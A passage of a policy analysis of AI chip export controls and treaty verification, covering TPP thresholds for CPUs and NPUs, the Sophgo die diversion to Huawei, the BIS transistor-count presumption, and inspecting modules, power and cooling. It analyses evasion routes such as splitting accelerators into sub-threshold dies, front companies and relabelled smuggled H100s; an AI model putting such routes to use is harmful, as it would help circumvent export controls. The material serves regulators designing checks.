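Intel could avoid the controls by switching AMX off. Using only its vector units, the 6980P would have a TPP of 839 at 3.2 GHz, far below both tiers. CSET expected American designers to sell such versions in China. It noted that Intel had already disabled a vector extension on its 2021 Alder Lake CPUs, first in microcode and later with fuses.

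Core count doesn't show which CPUs have AMX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 Clearwater Forest puts 18A in the data center* lists a CPU with 288 smaller cores that run at 2.8 GHz when all are busy. For the Xeon 6 versions with these smaller cores, Intel lists no AMX, only vector instructions half as wide as the 6980P's. If each core does 128 8-bit operations per cycle, the chip's TPP is about 830. That is an eighth of the 6980P's TPP at 3.2 GHz, even though the chip has more than twice as many cores.

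### Could many small chips replace an accelerator?

NPUs are much further below the thresholds. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* calculates their speed as twice the number of multiply-accumulate units times the clock speed, usually for 8-bit numbers. Qualcomm's 2024 laptop NPU does 45 trillion operations per second, which would take about 16,000 multiply-accumulate units at 1.4 GHz. Its TPP is 45 × 8 = 360. Current laptop NPUs do roughly 40–80 trillion operations per second, so their TPP is roughly 320–640. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* points out that some companies advertise sparse speeds rather than dense ones, so an "80 TOPS" NPU could have a TPP of only 320.

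An NPU would need to do 200 trillion operations per second to reach 1,600, the lowest TPP in the entry. The CPU and graphics processor on the same chip also count towards the total, so some PC chips will be closer to the limit than their NPUs alone.

Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* considers whether adversaries could use small deep-learning accelerators to run powerful models without exceeding the export thresholds. Forty-four of Qualcomm's 2024 laptop NPUs equal one H100 in total processing performance (TPP). Total memory bandwidth would not be an obstacle. If each laptop had two of the LPDDR5 modules that Ma and Patterson list, at 51 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each, the 44 laptops would have about 4,500 GB/s in total, compared with the H100's 3,350 GB/s.

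However, no single chip can use all of that bandwidth. A 70-billion-parameter model of 140 gigabytes would be spread across all 44 laptops, about 3.2 gigabytes on each. If each laptop held a few of the model's layers and passed its result to the next, a token would take about 1.4 seconds, compared with 29 milliseconds on an H200. The laptops could work on other users' tokens in the meantime, so together they would produce a reasonable amount of text, but each user would wait a long time for an answer.

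To answer one user faster, the laptops would have to split every matrix and exchange results after each part. A model with 80 layers needs about 160 exchanges per token. At one millisecond each, the exchanges alone would take 160 milliseconds, more than five times as long as the H200 takes to generate the token.

Training would be harder still. With 10-gigabit network connections, the 44 laptops could send 55 GB/s in total, about as much as the network card of one of DeepSeek's H800s. But the H800 also has 200 GB/s of NVLink in each direction, and much of the traffic between the laptops would be data that never has to leave an H800. Matching the TPP of the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 would take about 90,000 laptops. Small chips could therefore plausibly run finished models, though slowly, but they are poorly suited to training large ones.

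Server CPUs are a more realistic substitute. heise online's *Intel Xeon 6* lists up to 845 GB/s of memory bandwidth per processor for the 6900P series, including the 6980P, so four would have slightly more bandwidth than an H100. Their combined TPP would be about 17,900, even at the lower estimate of 4,470 each. They would draw up to 2,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and the links between them would be slower. A government with plenty of electricity and no accelerators might accept these drawbacks.

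These CPUs would also complicate a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, and 57 of these CPUs would exceed that. Counting CPUs would extend the limit to many data centres that do no AI work, while ignoring them would let an owner assemble far more computing power than the draft allows.

### AMD's MI300A

AMD's MI300A, from 2023, combines a CPU and an accelerator in one package. It has three CPU dies with 24 cores in total, six GPU dies and eight stacks of HBM. AMD also sells the MI300X, an accelerator with eight of the same GPU dies and no CPU dies. El Capitan, an American supercomputer for nuclear weapons research, has more than 44,000 MI300As.

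An inspector could easily identify AMD's MI300A. Its eight HBM stacks would be visible on the packaging line, and its GPU wafers at the foundry are the same as the MI300X's. Its TPP is about 15,700, almost the same as an H100's, so US law covers it regardless of its intended use.

The MI300A is harder to classify by purpose. Its main customers bought it for scientific simulation, so AMD could argue that it doesn't meet the core of the treaty draft's definition, "designed primarily for AI computations". The draft can still cover it as hardware that buyers could repurpose. A rule that exempted CPUs would be easier to evade. The MI300A can run an operating system without any other processor, so in that sense it is a CPU. If that were enough for an exemption, any designer could get one by adding a few CPU cores to an accelerator.

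Even if each of the MI300A's 24 CPU cores did 256 8-bit operations per cycle at 3.7 GHz, together they would contribute a TPP of about 180, or 1% of the package's total. An exemption for CPUs could therefore exclude the MI300A by requiring that CPU cores supply most of a package's TPP. But the 6980P would pass that test however fast its matrix engines became, because AMX is part of the CPU core.

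### Where to draw the line

A rule could cover every chip with a matrix engine. The engine is part of the chip's design before the first wafer is made, and neither fuses nor firmware can remove it, so a specialist with the layout file could check for it without knowing the chip's clock speed or customer. The rule would cover the H100 and accelerators with reduced performance, such as the H20. But it would also cover hundreds of millions of laptops and phones, and it could miss an ACE processor that reuses its vector multipliers for matrix operations.

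A performance threshold avoids most of those false positives. It reflects what regulators care about, and an H100 outperforms a laptop NPU by at least 25-fold, so the exact threshold would hardly affect how either is classified. It works less well for server CPUs, because the same chip can fall above or below 4,800 depending on which clock speed is used, and rising core counts will push more products over the threshold with each generation.

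The share of a chip's silicon devoted to matrix engines comes closest to the idea of a chip built mainly for AI, and it would explain why a Xeon differs from an H100. However, it ignores how large the matrix engines are. Suppose a server CPU has 2,000 square mm of silicon, half of it cores, and AMX takes 12% of each core. The matrix engines would cover 120 square mm, or 6% of the total. A 150 square mm laptop chip with 20% of its area in an NPU would devote only 30 square mm to it, yet a rule based on share would flag the laptop chip first. A designer could also lower the share by adding cache or CPU dies. The MI300A, for example, has a lower share than the MI300X because it includes CPU dies. Even accelerators may not have a very high share, because they need so much room for caches, memory connections and links.

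Performance is the best of these tests for deciding which products a rule covers, provided that the regulator specifies the clock speed. For CPUs, the fairest choice would be the highest speed at which all the matrix engines can run together. Makers would have to publish that speed, and testers could check it on a finished chip. The layout is still useful earlier, before the wafers leave the foundry. If it shows neither a matrix engine nor the registers for one, a specialist could use the width of the CPU's vector units to calculate a low upper bound on its TPP and clear most such designs.

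## The US rule that uses transistor count and memory as a substitute

In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had made a processor die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator. The United States had barred sales of such dies to Huawei since 2020. The House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. According to the committee, Huawei also used them in the Ascend 910C. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

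The committee puts the orders at about $500 million worth of wafers and "millions" of dies. A rough calculation supports this. TSMC made the dies on a 7 nm process. If each wafer cost $10,000, about half the 3 nm price that Graening and colleagues use, and held 67 dies near the reticle limit, Sophgo would have received 3.35 million dies, of which about 2 million would have worked at a yield of 61%.

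Neither the area nor the process node of the dies made the orders illegal. TSMC could not easily check the performance Sophgo claimed, because performance is hard to judge even from a design file. The dies also left TSMC unpackaged, so its workers never saw them beside Huawei's memory. An engineer who recognised an AI design would still have needed to know that it was for Huawei.

TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. In August 2026, almost two years after the discovery, the committee still described the $1 billion penalty as potential.

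### The 2023 warning sign

In October 2023, while Sophgo was placing its orders, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added a physical test for foundries to its "red flags", the circumstances that oblige an exporter to investigate a sale. It told foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) very probably needed a licence for countries of concern, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. The foundry then had to ask about the product's use, user and destination. If the answers left doubts, it had to ask the Bureau for advice or apply for a licence.

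The test worked poorly for bare dies because it required both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and at least 50 billion transistors. A foundry that doesn't package the chip has to learn about the HBM from the customer or find the memory connections in the layout. The transistor threshold was also high for a 7 nm die. Nvidia's A100, made at 7 nm, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square mm. At the same density, a die smaller than about 760 square mm would have fallen below the threshold.

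In January 2025 the Bureau acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could reach its performance thresholds. The warning sign did not help foundries identify those chips, even if a customer planned to combine several in one package.

### The 2025 presumption

The January 2025 rule put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A foundry or outside packager must now presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in the stricter tier of entry 3A090 and is for data centres. The presumption does not apply to other businesses, such as laptop retailers.

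As originally written, the rule let a manufacturer overcome the presumption if one of three parties vouched for the chip.

| Who vouches | Who qualifies | What they confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Companies the US government has approved, or "authorised" ones | Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density are outside the stricter tier |
| Foundry | Any foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo | Transistor count is below the threshold |
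| Packager | Companies on an approved list | Transistor count is below the threshold |

The threshold is 30 billion transistors for the whole package, and until the end of 2026 it applies with or without HBM. A package without HBM may have up to 35 billion if the manufacturer ships it in 2027 and up to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, although the Bureau presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue.

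The note that contains these thresholds also has a drafting error. Its last paragraph requires manufacturers to presume that a chip is covered if its transistor count is "below" 30 billion, but the Bureau's explanation of the rule applies the presumption to chips that exceed the threshold.

The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. A government committee decides who joins it. According to the law firm WSGR, the committee considers an applicant's compliance with export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of computing resources, and its relationships with other companies. The list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

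Authorised designers don't need the committee's approval during a transition period. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be based in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their products, which the foundry passes to the Bureau every quarter, with product names and the number of chips sold.

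The transition was due to end on 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied for approval can be authorised, and the status lasts 180 days from the date they applied. A company that applies on 31 December would keep it until 29 June 2027. On a literal reading, a company that applied before 4 July 2026 would lose its status as soon as the transition ends, unless the committee had approved the company by then.

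### The November 2026 change

For more than a year, it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the rule. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement from another January 2025 rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China warned that a foundry could conclude that its duties had lapsed as a result, although the committee believed that TSMC and others were still following them. It urged the Bureau to confirm the rule or write a new licence requirement for foundries.

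Other members of Congress wanted a stricter rule. The Star's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* (2026) reports that in June two senators, one from each party, asked the government to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

The Bureau's rule of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and made it harder to overcome. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that a foundry or packager can no longer overcome the presumption by confirming the transistor count if the designer is in one of the affected countries or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one.

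The affected countries are those in US country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, and five that the Bureau added because of the risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Designers there can now use only the route through approved or authorised status, while designers elsewhere can still use all three.

Chinese companies can't use the remaining route either, because the January 2025 rule bars them and their foreign subsidiaries from both kinds of status. A Chinese company that designs a small 12 nm camera chip would therefore seem unable to overcome the presumption, even if the chip has only a few billion transistors. The foundry would have to treat the chip as a data-centre accelerator and follow the corresponding licence rules. A designer in Singapore with no Chinese parent could still apply for approval.

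According to 이, the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make AI chips with transistor counts just below the threshold. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the routes the Bureau has narrowed. 이 expects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers to suffer, since six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean.

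The rule may still change. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

### Estimating the transistor count

The legal measure is called the "aggregated approximated transistor count". The manufacturer estimates the count for each advanced logic die in the package and adds up the results:

Approximated transistor count = die area × transistor density of the process node

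The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. A real die usually has fewer, because some of its area goes to connections, analogue circuits and other parts that designers can't pack as tightly. The Bureau accepts that the estimate may be much too high. If the estimate is below the threshold, the true count should be too.

For chips close to the threshold, the foundry can instead get a more accurate transistor count by running standard design-checking software on the layout file, but its contract with the customer may not allow this.

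The rule doesn't list densities for individual processes, but finished chips give a minimum, since a process can fit at least as many transistors per square millimetre as any chip made with it. The table uses the transistor counts Nvidia publishes for three of its dies and, for 3 nm, an estimate for TSMC's N3E process.

| Process | Evidence | Density (millions per square mm) | Area for 30 billion transistors (square mm) |
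|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | Tesla P100: 15.3 billion on 610 square mm | At least 25 | At most 1,200 |
| 7 nm | A100: 54.2 billion on 826 square mm | At least 66 | At most 460 |
| 5 nm family | RTX 4090: 76.3 billion on 609 square mm | At least 125 | At most 240 |
| 3 nm | Estimate for N3E | About 216 | About 139 |

A single die made at 16 nm, the oldest process the rule covers, probably can't reach the transistor threshold. Even at the reticle limit of 858 square mm, it would need 35 million transistors per square mm, about 40% more than the P100 has. At 3 nm, a die only slightly larger than a phone processor reaches the threshold.

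For the H100's GH100 die, the estimate is at least 27% too high. TSMC makes this die on the same process as the RTX 4090's die, which has about 125 million transistors per square mm. Multiplying that density by the GH100's area of 814 square mm gives about 102 billion transistors, but Nvidia's published count is 80 billion. The estimate would be even higher if the process can fit more transistors per square mm than the RTX 4090's die has. The error doesn't change how the rule treats the GH100, because both figures are far above the 30 billion threshold.

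The error can put a laptop chip over the threshold. Apple's M4, which TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 28 billion transistors according to Apple. Its quick estimate would fall below the current threshold only if its die were smaller than 139 square mm, which would require at least 93% of the density that the process allows. At a more typical 80%, the die would measure about 162 square mm and the estimate would be 35 billion transistors, which is above the current threshold and not below the 2027 one.

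The layout file would probably clear the chip, because the true transistor count is 2 billion below the threshold. Apple doesn't need either method, since it is an approved designer and can provide a datasheet instead. But an unlisted company with an identical chip would have to persuade its foundry or packager to count the transistors.

### Performance below the threshold

The Bureau considers a package with fewer transistors than the threshold "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. But the number of transistors an accelerator needs for a given performance has fallen quickly. The table shows each accelerator's TPP per transistor and the TPP that a 30-billion-transistor chip would have at the same ratio.

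| Accelerator | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP per billion transistors | TPP with 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 4,992 | 92 | 2,800 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 80 | 15,824 | 198 | 5,900 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 185 | About 60,000 | 324 | 9,700 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 336 | 140,000 | 417 | 12,500 |

The 2023 threshold of 50 billion transistors made sense for chips like the A100. A chip with the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors needs about 52 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800, while one with the H100's ratio needs only 24 billion. A chip with Rubin's ratio and just under 30 billion transistors would have almost 80% of an H100's TPP.

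A small chip may not match a large one's ratio of performance to transistors, because it still needs circuits for memory and external connections. AMD's MI355X suggests the difference need not be large. An eighth of its package, with one compute die and one HBM stack, would have about 23 billion transistors and a TPP of about 7,500. A buyer who joined eight such chips would have the MI355X's total performance, but with slower links between the parts.

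Such a chip's performance still places it in the stricter tier despite its low transistor count, and a foundry that knew this would have to follow the licence rules. The low count only removes the presumption, so a foundry that doesn't know the true performance can still believe a false datasheet. Sophgo exploited the same weakness, though here the chips are smaller.

The rising thresholds for chips without HBM will make the problem worse. At Rubin's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 40 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 16,700, slightly more than an H100. The lack of HBM would slow it less in training than when answering users. The threshold would have to fall over time to keep identifying accelerators, but it is rising because ordinary chips are gaining transistors.

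### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association sent the Bureau a list of objections in March 2025. Its broadest request was to exempt every chip with fewer than 10 billion transistors, because such chips are unlikely to be useful for AI training. The association suggested that if the Bureau was worried about small chips with HBM, it could limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such as a connection to another die.

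That restriction would matter because a designer could divide the GH100's 80 billion transistors among nine dies with fewer than 10 billion each. If the exemption applied to each die, the foundry would have nothing to check. An exemption for complete packages would be safer, but it would still let some accelerators through. A data-centre chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 1,980 and a performance density of 19, which would put it in the stricter tier.

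The association also asked for an exemption for prototypes. Foundries often print designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer receives a few hundred dies. The association argued that this is too few to support AI applications. If the Bureau wanted a limit, the association suggested allowing each user up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per batch.

Six hundred small dies would be of little use to a commercial AI company. But if each had 30 billion transistors and the H100's performance per transistor, together they would equal about 225 H100s, far above the limit of 16 in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. A customer could also order several batches, so such an exemption would also need an annual limit for each user.

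Test chips that a foundry makes for itself are a much easier case because no customer receives them. The association wanted to exempt them even if an outside packager handles them, as long as they return to the foundry, which can count how many come back.

The association also wanted the Bureau to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing, from the count. Designers add them to empty parts of a layout so that etching and polishing affect the whole surface evenly. The rule requires manufacturers who use the layout file to estimate both "active and passive" transistors, but doesn't specify whether dummies count as passive. If they do, and if Apple's transistor count for the M4 leaves them out, dummies equal to just over 7% of that count would bring the chip to the threshold.

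The most serious practical objection was about timing. If the designer has no approved or authorised status, the foundry needs the packager's confirmation before it can send the wafers, when the package doesn't exist yet. The association pointed out that the packager can describe only the planned design, and needs technical details from the foundry even for that. It asked the Bureau to let foundries ship to approved packagers without the confirmation.

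Dropping the confirmation would remove the foundry's only evidence of what the package will contain. A second check after packaging would be better. The packager could report how many dies it received, put into each product and scrapped. The Bureau's licence exception for HBM already requires a similar count of memory stacks.

The association also argued that only the company that assembles a package can check its transistor count, so a company that offers only testing shouldn't be able to vouch for that count. It asked the Bureau to extend approval to the wholly owned subsidiaries of approved companies. The November 2026 change makes that request more important, because a foundry or packager can no longer use a transistor count to vouch for an American company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.

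The Bureau's April 2026 amendment changed only the end date of the transition for authorised designers. In November, the presumption was still described as beginning at 16/14 nm, with a basic threshold of 30 billion transistors.

### Physical evidence and trusted companies

The rule's physical evidence is good but limited. Foundries and packagers can calculate an upper limit on the transistor count from the process node, the die area and the number of dies in the package, without relying on the customer's claims. The least certain input is the transistor density, because the foundry supplies that figure and has a commercial reason to choose a low one.

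Most accelerators never go through this check. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent company), and Amazon are all approved designers, so their own statements of TPP settle whether the presumption applies, and the foundry doesn't have to count transistors. The government is relying on these companies having a lot to lose if they lie. The transistor count serves mainly to clear small chips from less familiar designers.

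The 2025 rule would have made Sophgo's scheme much harder. As a Chinese company, Sophgo couldn't have vouched for its own dies, and TSMC would have had to treat them as controlled if it sent them to an unapproved packager. For the scheme to work, an approved packager would have had to lie about the transistor count or lose track of the dies. Under the November 2026 rule, even an honest count would not have overcome the presumption.

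These protections depend on knowing who owns the customer. Suppose Chinese investors secretly controlled a new design company in Taiwan. Until the end of 2026, it could pass as an authorised designer and give TSMC a false datasheet, and TSMC would not need to confirm a transistor count. The Bureau requires the foundry to complete a questionnaire about such customers, covering whether they are legitimate businesses, whether they appear to be overpaying, and whether the delivery address belongs to a freight company. The Bureau would also see from the quarterly reports if a little-known company had bought a million large dies.

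From 2027 the company would have to apply for approval to keep its status, and applicants must disclose their ownership and accept inspections by US officials. These requirements would probably expose a crude front company, but a well-established business with real products and a hidden arrangement with Huawei would be harder to detect. Applying could also give such a business 180 days to place orders.

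An international agreement could use the rule's physical tests. Inspectors in any country could multiply die area by transistor density to estimate the transistor count, and count the memory stacks in a package. The rule's reliance on the word of approved designers would be harder to adopt. Washington's trust in Nvidia would give the Chinese government little reason to accept the company's word, so inspectors would have to check approved designers' chips as well.

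## Modules, power draw and cooling after packaging

To run, a packaged accelerator needs a board that supplies hundreds of watts at about one volt, connects it to a host processor and other accelerators, and has room for a large cooler. An inspector can therefore look at the connectors, power circuits and cooling as well as the chip.

### Module types

Nvidia sells many of its accelerators as SXM modules. Each is a bare board with the package in the middle, power converters around it and connectors on the underside. The module lies flat on a baseboard, usually with seven others. The connectors are Nvidia's own design, so an inspector who recognises them has almost certainly found a data-centre processor.

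Other companies use the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), an open standard from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. The group's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75* requires a board of 102 by 170 mm with two 688-pin connectors on its underside, 107 mm apart. An inspector could check these dimensions with a ruler, but would have to allow for older modules. Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* gives the length of the original design as 165 mm. AMD's MI355X is an OAM, and so are the Gaudi and Gaudi2 accelerators, according to Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification*. Scientific computing also uses the standard, so an OAM isn't always an AI accelerator.

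Designers can reach the market faster with an ordinary PCIe card, which plugs into a slot found in most servers and desktop computers. However, signals lose strength on the way to the slot, and fast links between cards need extra cables or bridges.

Nvidia's GB200 board carries one CPU and two Blackwell accelerators. A rack-scale system combines 36 of these boards (72 accelerators) with switch chips and a dense block of copper cables at the back.

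| Form | What an inspector can see with the power off | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|
| SXM module | Flat board, Nvidia connectors underneath | Very little |
| OAM | Standard dimensions, two 688-pin connectors | Scientific processors |
| PCIe card | Metal bracket, contacts along one edge | Gaming, network and programmable cards |
| CPU and GPU board | Several large packages on one board | Server motherboards |
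| Rack-scale system | Coolant pipes, cable block, identical trays | Supercomputer racks |

According to the Open Compute Project, many OAM packages have no lid, and a technician can replace the main heatsink in the field. An inspector could remove it and count the processor dies and memory stacks, as one could on the packaging line. The bare dies are fragile, so someone would have to refit the heatsink carefully, with fresh thermal material.

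Many boards also store a record of their identity. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* lists a standard format for this record and a separate protocol for attestation, in which a device proves its identity cryptographically. Reading the record would probably require powering only a small part of the board. A smuggler could rewrite the record, but forging the cryptographic proof would be much harder.

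Labels are the easiest evidence to read and to fake. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a scheme in which smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels on H100s and H200s with labels from an invented company. A customs officer who recognized the shape of an SXM module would have had reason to doubt the new labels.

### Ambiguous cards and bare packages

Most identification errors at this stage involve PCIe cards. Neither fans nor display sockets reliably distinguish server cards from gaming cards. Server cards usually have no fans, because the server blows air through them, while gaming cards have two or three, but a workshop can replace a gaming card's fans with a slim cooler that fits a server. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre card, has four display sockets.

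Contacts for a bridge between cards don't reliably identify an AI accelerator either. The H100's PCIe version has them, but so does the RTX 3090 gaming card, and the L40S accelerator has none.

Network cards usually have cable sockets on the bracket, but some AI accelerators do too. Tenstorrent, a chip designer, sells AI cards with network sockets so that buyers can connect them directly to each other. Programmable cards can also have a fanless heatsink, network sockets and HBM. To identify any of these cards, an officer needs the exact product name or has to remove the cooler and read the markings on the chip.

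Bare packages are a more serious gap because they don't yet have any of the features of a module. They are also small. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100s in an unmonitored cluster. If each package is 6 cm square, 16 of them would cover a square 24 cm across. By comparison, a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg.

A buyer of bare packages would still need working firmware and a board with suitable power converters, which a government or large electronics company could probably obtain. Inspectors who checked only modules would miss any packages diverted earlier, so they would need to compare the packager's shipments with the number of modules built.

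### Rated power

A module's rated power, or thermal design power, is the heat its cooler must be able to remove during sustained work. The table gives makers' ratings, except for Rubin, whose range comes from press reports. The B300 figure is for its highest-power version.

| Product | Rated power (watts) | TPP | TPP per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators** | | | |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 300 | 2,000 | 6.7 |
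| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 400 | 4,992 | 12.5 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM (2022) | 700 | 15,824 | 22.6 |
| Nvidia L40S (2023) | 350 | About 5,900 | 17 |
| Nvidia H20 (2024) | 400 | 2,368 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 1,400 | 60,000 | 43 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 | About 60,000 | 43 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 1,800–2,300 | 140,000 | 61–78 |
| **Other chips** | | | |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 500 | About 4,470 | 8.9 |
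| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 575 | 6,704 | 11.7 |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | About 500 | — | — |

In this table, a threshold of 1,000 watts would flag only accelerators, but it would miss five of the eight. A threshold of 400 watts would catch all but the V100 and the L40S, but it would also flag the server CPU, the gaming card and the switch chip. A very high power rating is therefore good evidence that a product is an accelerator, but a modest rating is only weak evidence that it isn't one.

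The power supply is a weaker marker. Facebook lists limits for the first OAM design of 350 watts at 12 volts and 700 watts at 48 volts. At 48 volts, the same power needs a quarter of the current, which cuts the heat lost in the same wiring to a sixteenth. The later specification supports up to 1,000 watts at 44–59.5 volts, and AMD's MI355X exceeds that wattage. But telecom equipment and ordinary servers also use 48-volt supplies, and a 400-watt OAM has the same connectors as a 1,000-watt one.

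### Why power is a poor measure of computation

TPP per watt rises with each generation. For the A100 and the H100:

4,992 / 400 = 12.5 TPP per watt

15,824 / 700 = 22.6 TPP per watt

At the A100's ratio of power to performance, a chip needs about 385 watts to reach the stricter US performance threshold of 4,800. It needs 212 watts at the H100's ratio and 79 at Rubin's. A power threshold that identified accelerators in 2020 would therefore be several times too high now.

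Part of the increase comes from shorter number formats. The B300 reaches a TPP of 60,000 only with 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers its TPP is 40,000, or about 29 per watt. This reduces its improvement over the H100 in TPP per watt from 90% to 26%.

The ratio also varies within a generation. The PCIe version of the H100 has the same die as the SXM version but is rated at 350 watts. At its final published speed, it has a TPP of about 12,100, or 35 per watt. TPP assumes the peak clock speed, which the card may be unable to sustain on half the SXM version's power. AMD's MI355X is rated at 1,400 watts, 40% more than the MI350X's 1,000, but its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only about 9% higher.

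Operators can change the power draw as well. In the OAM standard, two pins let the host computer set one of four power levels, and another triggers an emergency reduction. Software can also cap the power. A meter on a working server therefore measures the power drawn under the operator's current settings and use, which may be well below the hardware's maximum.

These problems also apply to whole data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a site's computing power from its energy use, but says coarse measurements would probably reveal only large violations. The US threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, corresponds to about 960 kilowatts of A100s or 200 kilowatts of Rubins. An observer who knew only that a site's accelerators drew 500 kilowatts could not tell whether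 the site was above the threshold.

An observer might not be able to tell from a site's power draw that it had accelerators, because Bitcoin miners, computers built to repeat one cryptographic calculation, can draw 3,500 watts each and are useless for AI. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power draw could reveal what AI chips are doing if a government were trying to hide it.

### Cooling

In an air-cooled module, fans push air through a block of metal fins on top of the package. The Open Compute Project recommends no more than 0.158 cubic feet of air per minute for each watt, and at that flow the air warms by about 11°C. For 1,000 watts, that is about 4,500 litres of air per minute. About 1.3 litres of water per minute could carry away the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

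The specification puts the limit of air cooling at about 600 watts per module in a typical server with eight OAMs, some of which sit behind others in the airflow. Taller heatsinks and faster fans help only up to a point. The limit varies with the size of the dies and the design of the server. Server makers sell air-cooled systems with 700-watt H100s, and AMD offers the 1,000-watt MI350X for air cooling, so an inspector who looked only for liquid cooling would miss both.

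Liquid cooling replaces the fins with a cold plate, a flat metal block with narrow channels inside and a hose fitting at each end of the channels. Manifolds, which are usually vertical pipes at the back of the rack, carry coolant to and from each server. Quick-release couplings let a technician remove one server without draining the rest. All these parts are easy to recognise with the power off.

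The coolant can be warm. The specification allows a supply temperature of 15–50°C and gives a best-case thermal resistance of 0.02°C per watt for its reference cold plate. At that resistance, a 1,000-watt module would be about 20°C warmer than the coolant, or about 60°C with coolant at 40°C.

Liquid cooling alone is weak evidence of AI. The Fugaku supercomputer uses water to cool its A64FX processors, which have a very low TPP. Some servers with 500-watt CPUs, some Bitcoin miners and many gaming PCs are liquid-cooled too. A gaming PC is easy to recognize because its pump and radiator are inside the case, but a supercomputer rack can have the same manifolds as an AI rack. To tell those two apart, the inspector would have to open a server and identify the modules.

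Large cooling units outside a building may be visible from the air. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for them with satellites and using infrared images to find waste heat. They note that an owner could put the data centre underground or pump its heat into a large body of water.

### How US law classifies boards and servers

US law classifies a board or server by the chips in it. In the October 2023 Federal Register text, entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components if any chip in them meets the limits of 3A090.a, the stricter tier for chips. A module containing an H100 therefore has the same status as the H100, and so does a server containing that module. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had left out the lower tier by mistake and added it in spring 2024 as 4A090.b.

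Entry 4A090 doesn't add up the performance of separate chips. Eight H20s have a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100's, but the entry doesn't cover a server that contains them if no other chip in it meets the limits. An older entry for computers, 4A003, adds up the performance of multiple processors, but uses an earlier measure based on 64-bit arithmetic.

A single chip can subject a whole machine to export controls. A gaming PC with one RTX 5090 meets the control threshold because the card's TPP is above 4,800. The exporter may be able to use the NAC licence exception, which requires notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days before the first shipment to China. According to the Federal Register, the notice must include the TPP, the performance density and a datasheet showing how the product is designed and marketed. BIS has confirmed that the notification requirement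 applies to computers as well as to the chips inside them.

Some computers that meet the AI chip limits belong under export control entries other than 4A090, for example because of their encryption features. Since 2023, nine entries have had a separate paragraph, marked "z", for these products. A server with an H100 might therefore be listed as 5A992.z on its export papers, and a customs officer who searched only for "4A090" would miss it.

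Identifying the hardware also doesn't settle whether the shipment is legal. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explains that the licence requirement covers shipments to companies in other countries if they are based in China or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster notes that the rules for Malaysia and the four other countries added in November 2026 exclude certain buyers with American headquarters or parents. Two identical servers bound for Malaysia can therefore need different treatment depending on who owns the buyer.

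### The cost of inspection

Inspecting a module takes less skill than inspecting a wafer. A specialist may need a design file to recognise matrix engines on a wafer, and a packaging inspector needs access to the line or an X-ray machine. A module inspector often needs only a ruler, a screwdriver and a list of products. A performance test is far more demanding, because it needs a working system and someone who understands the chip.

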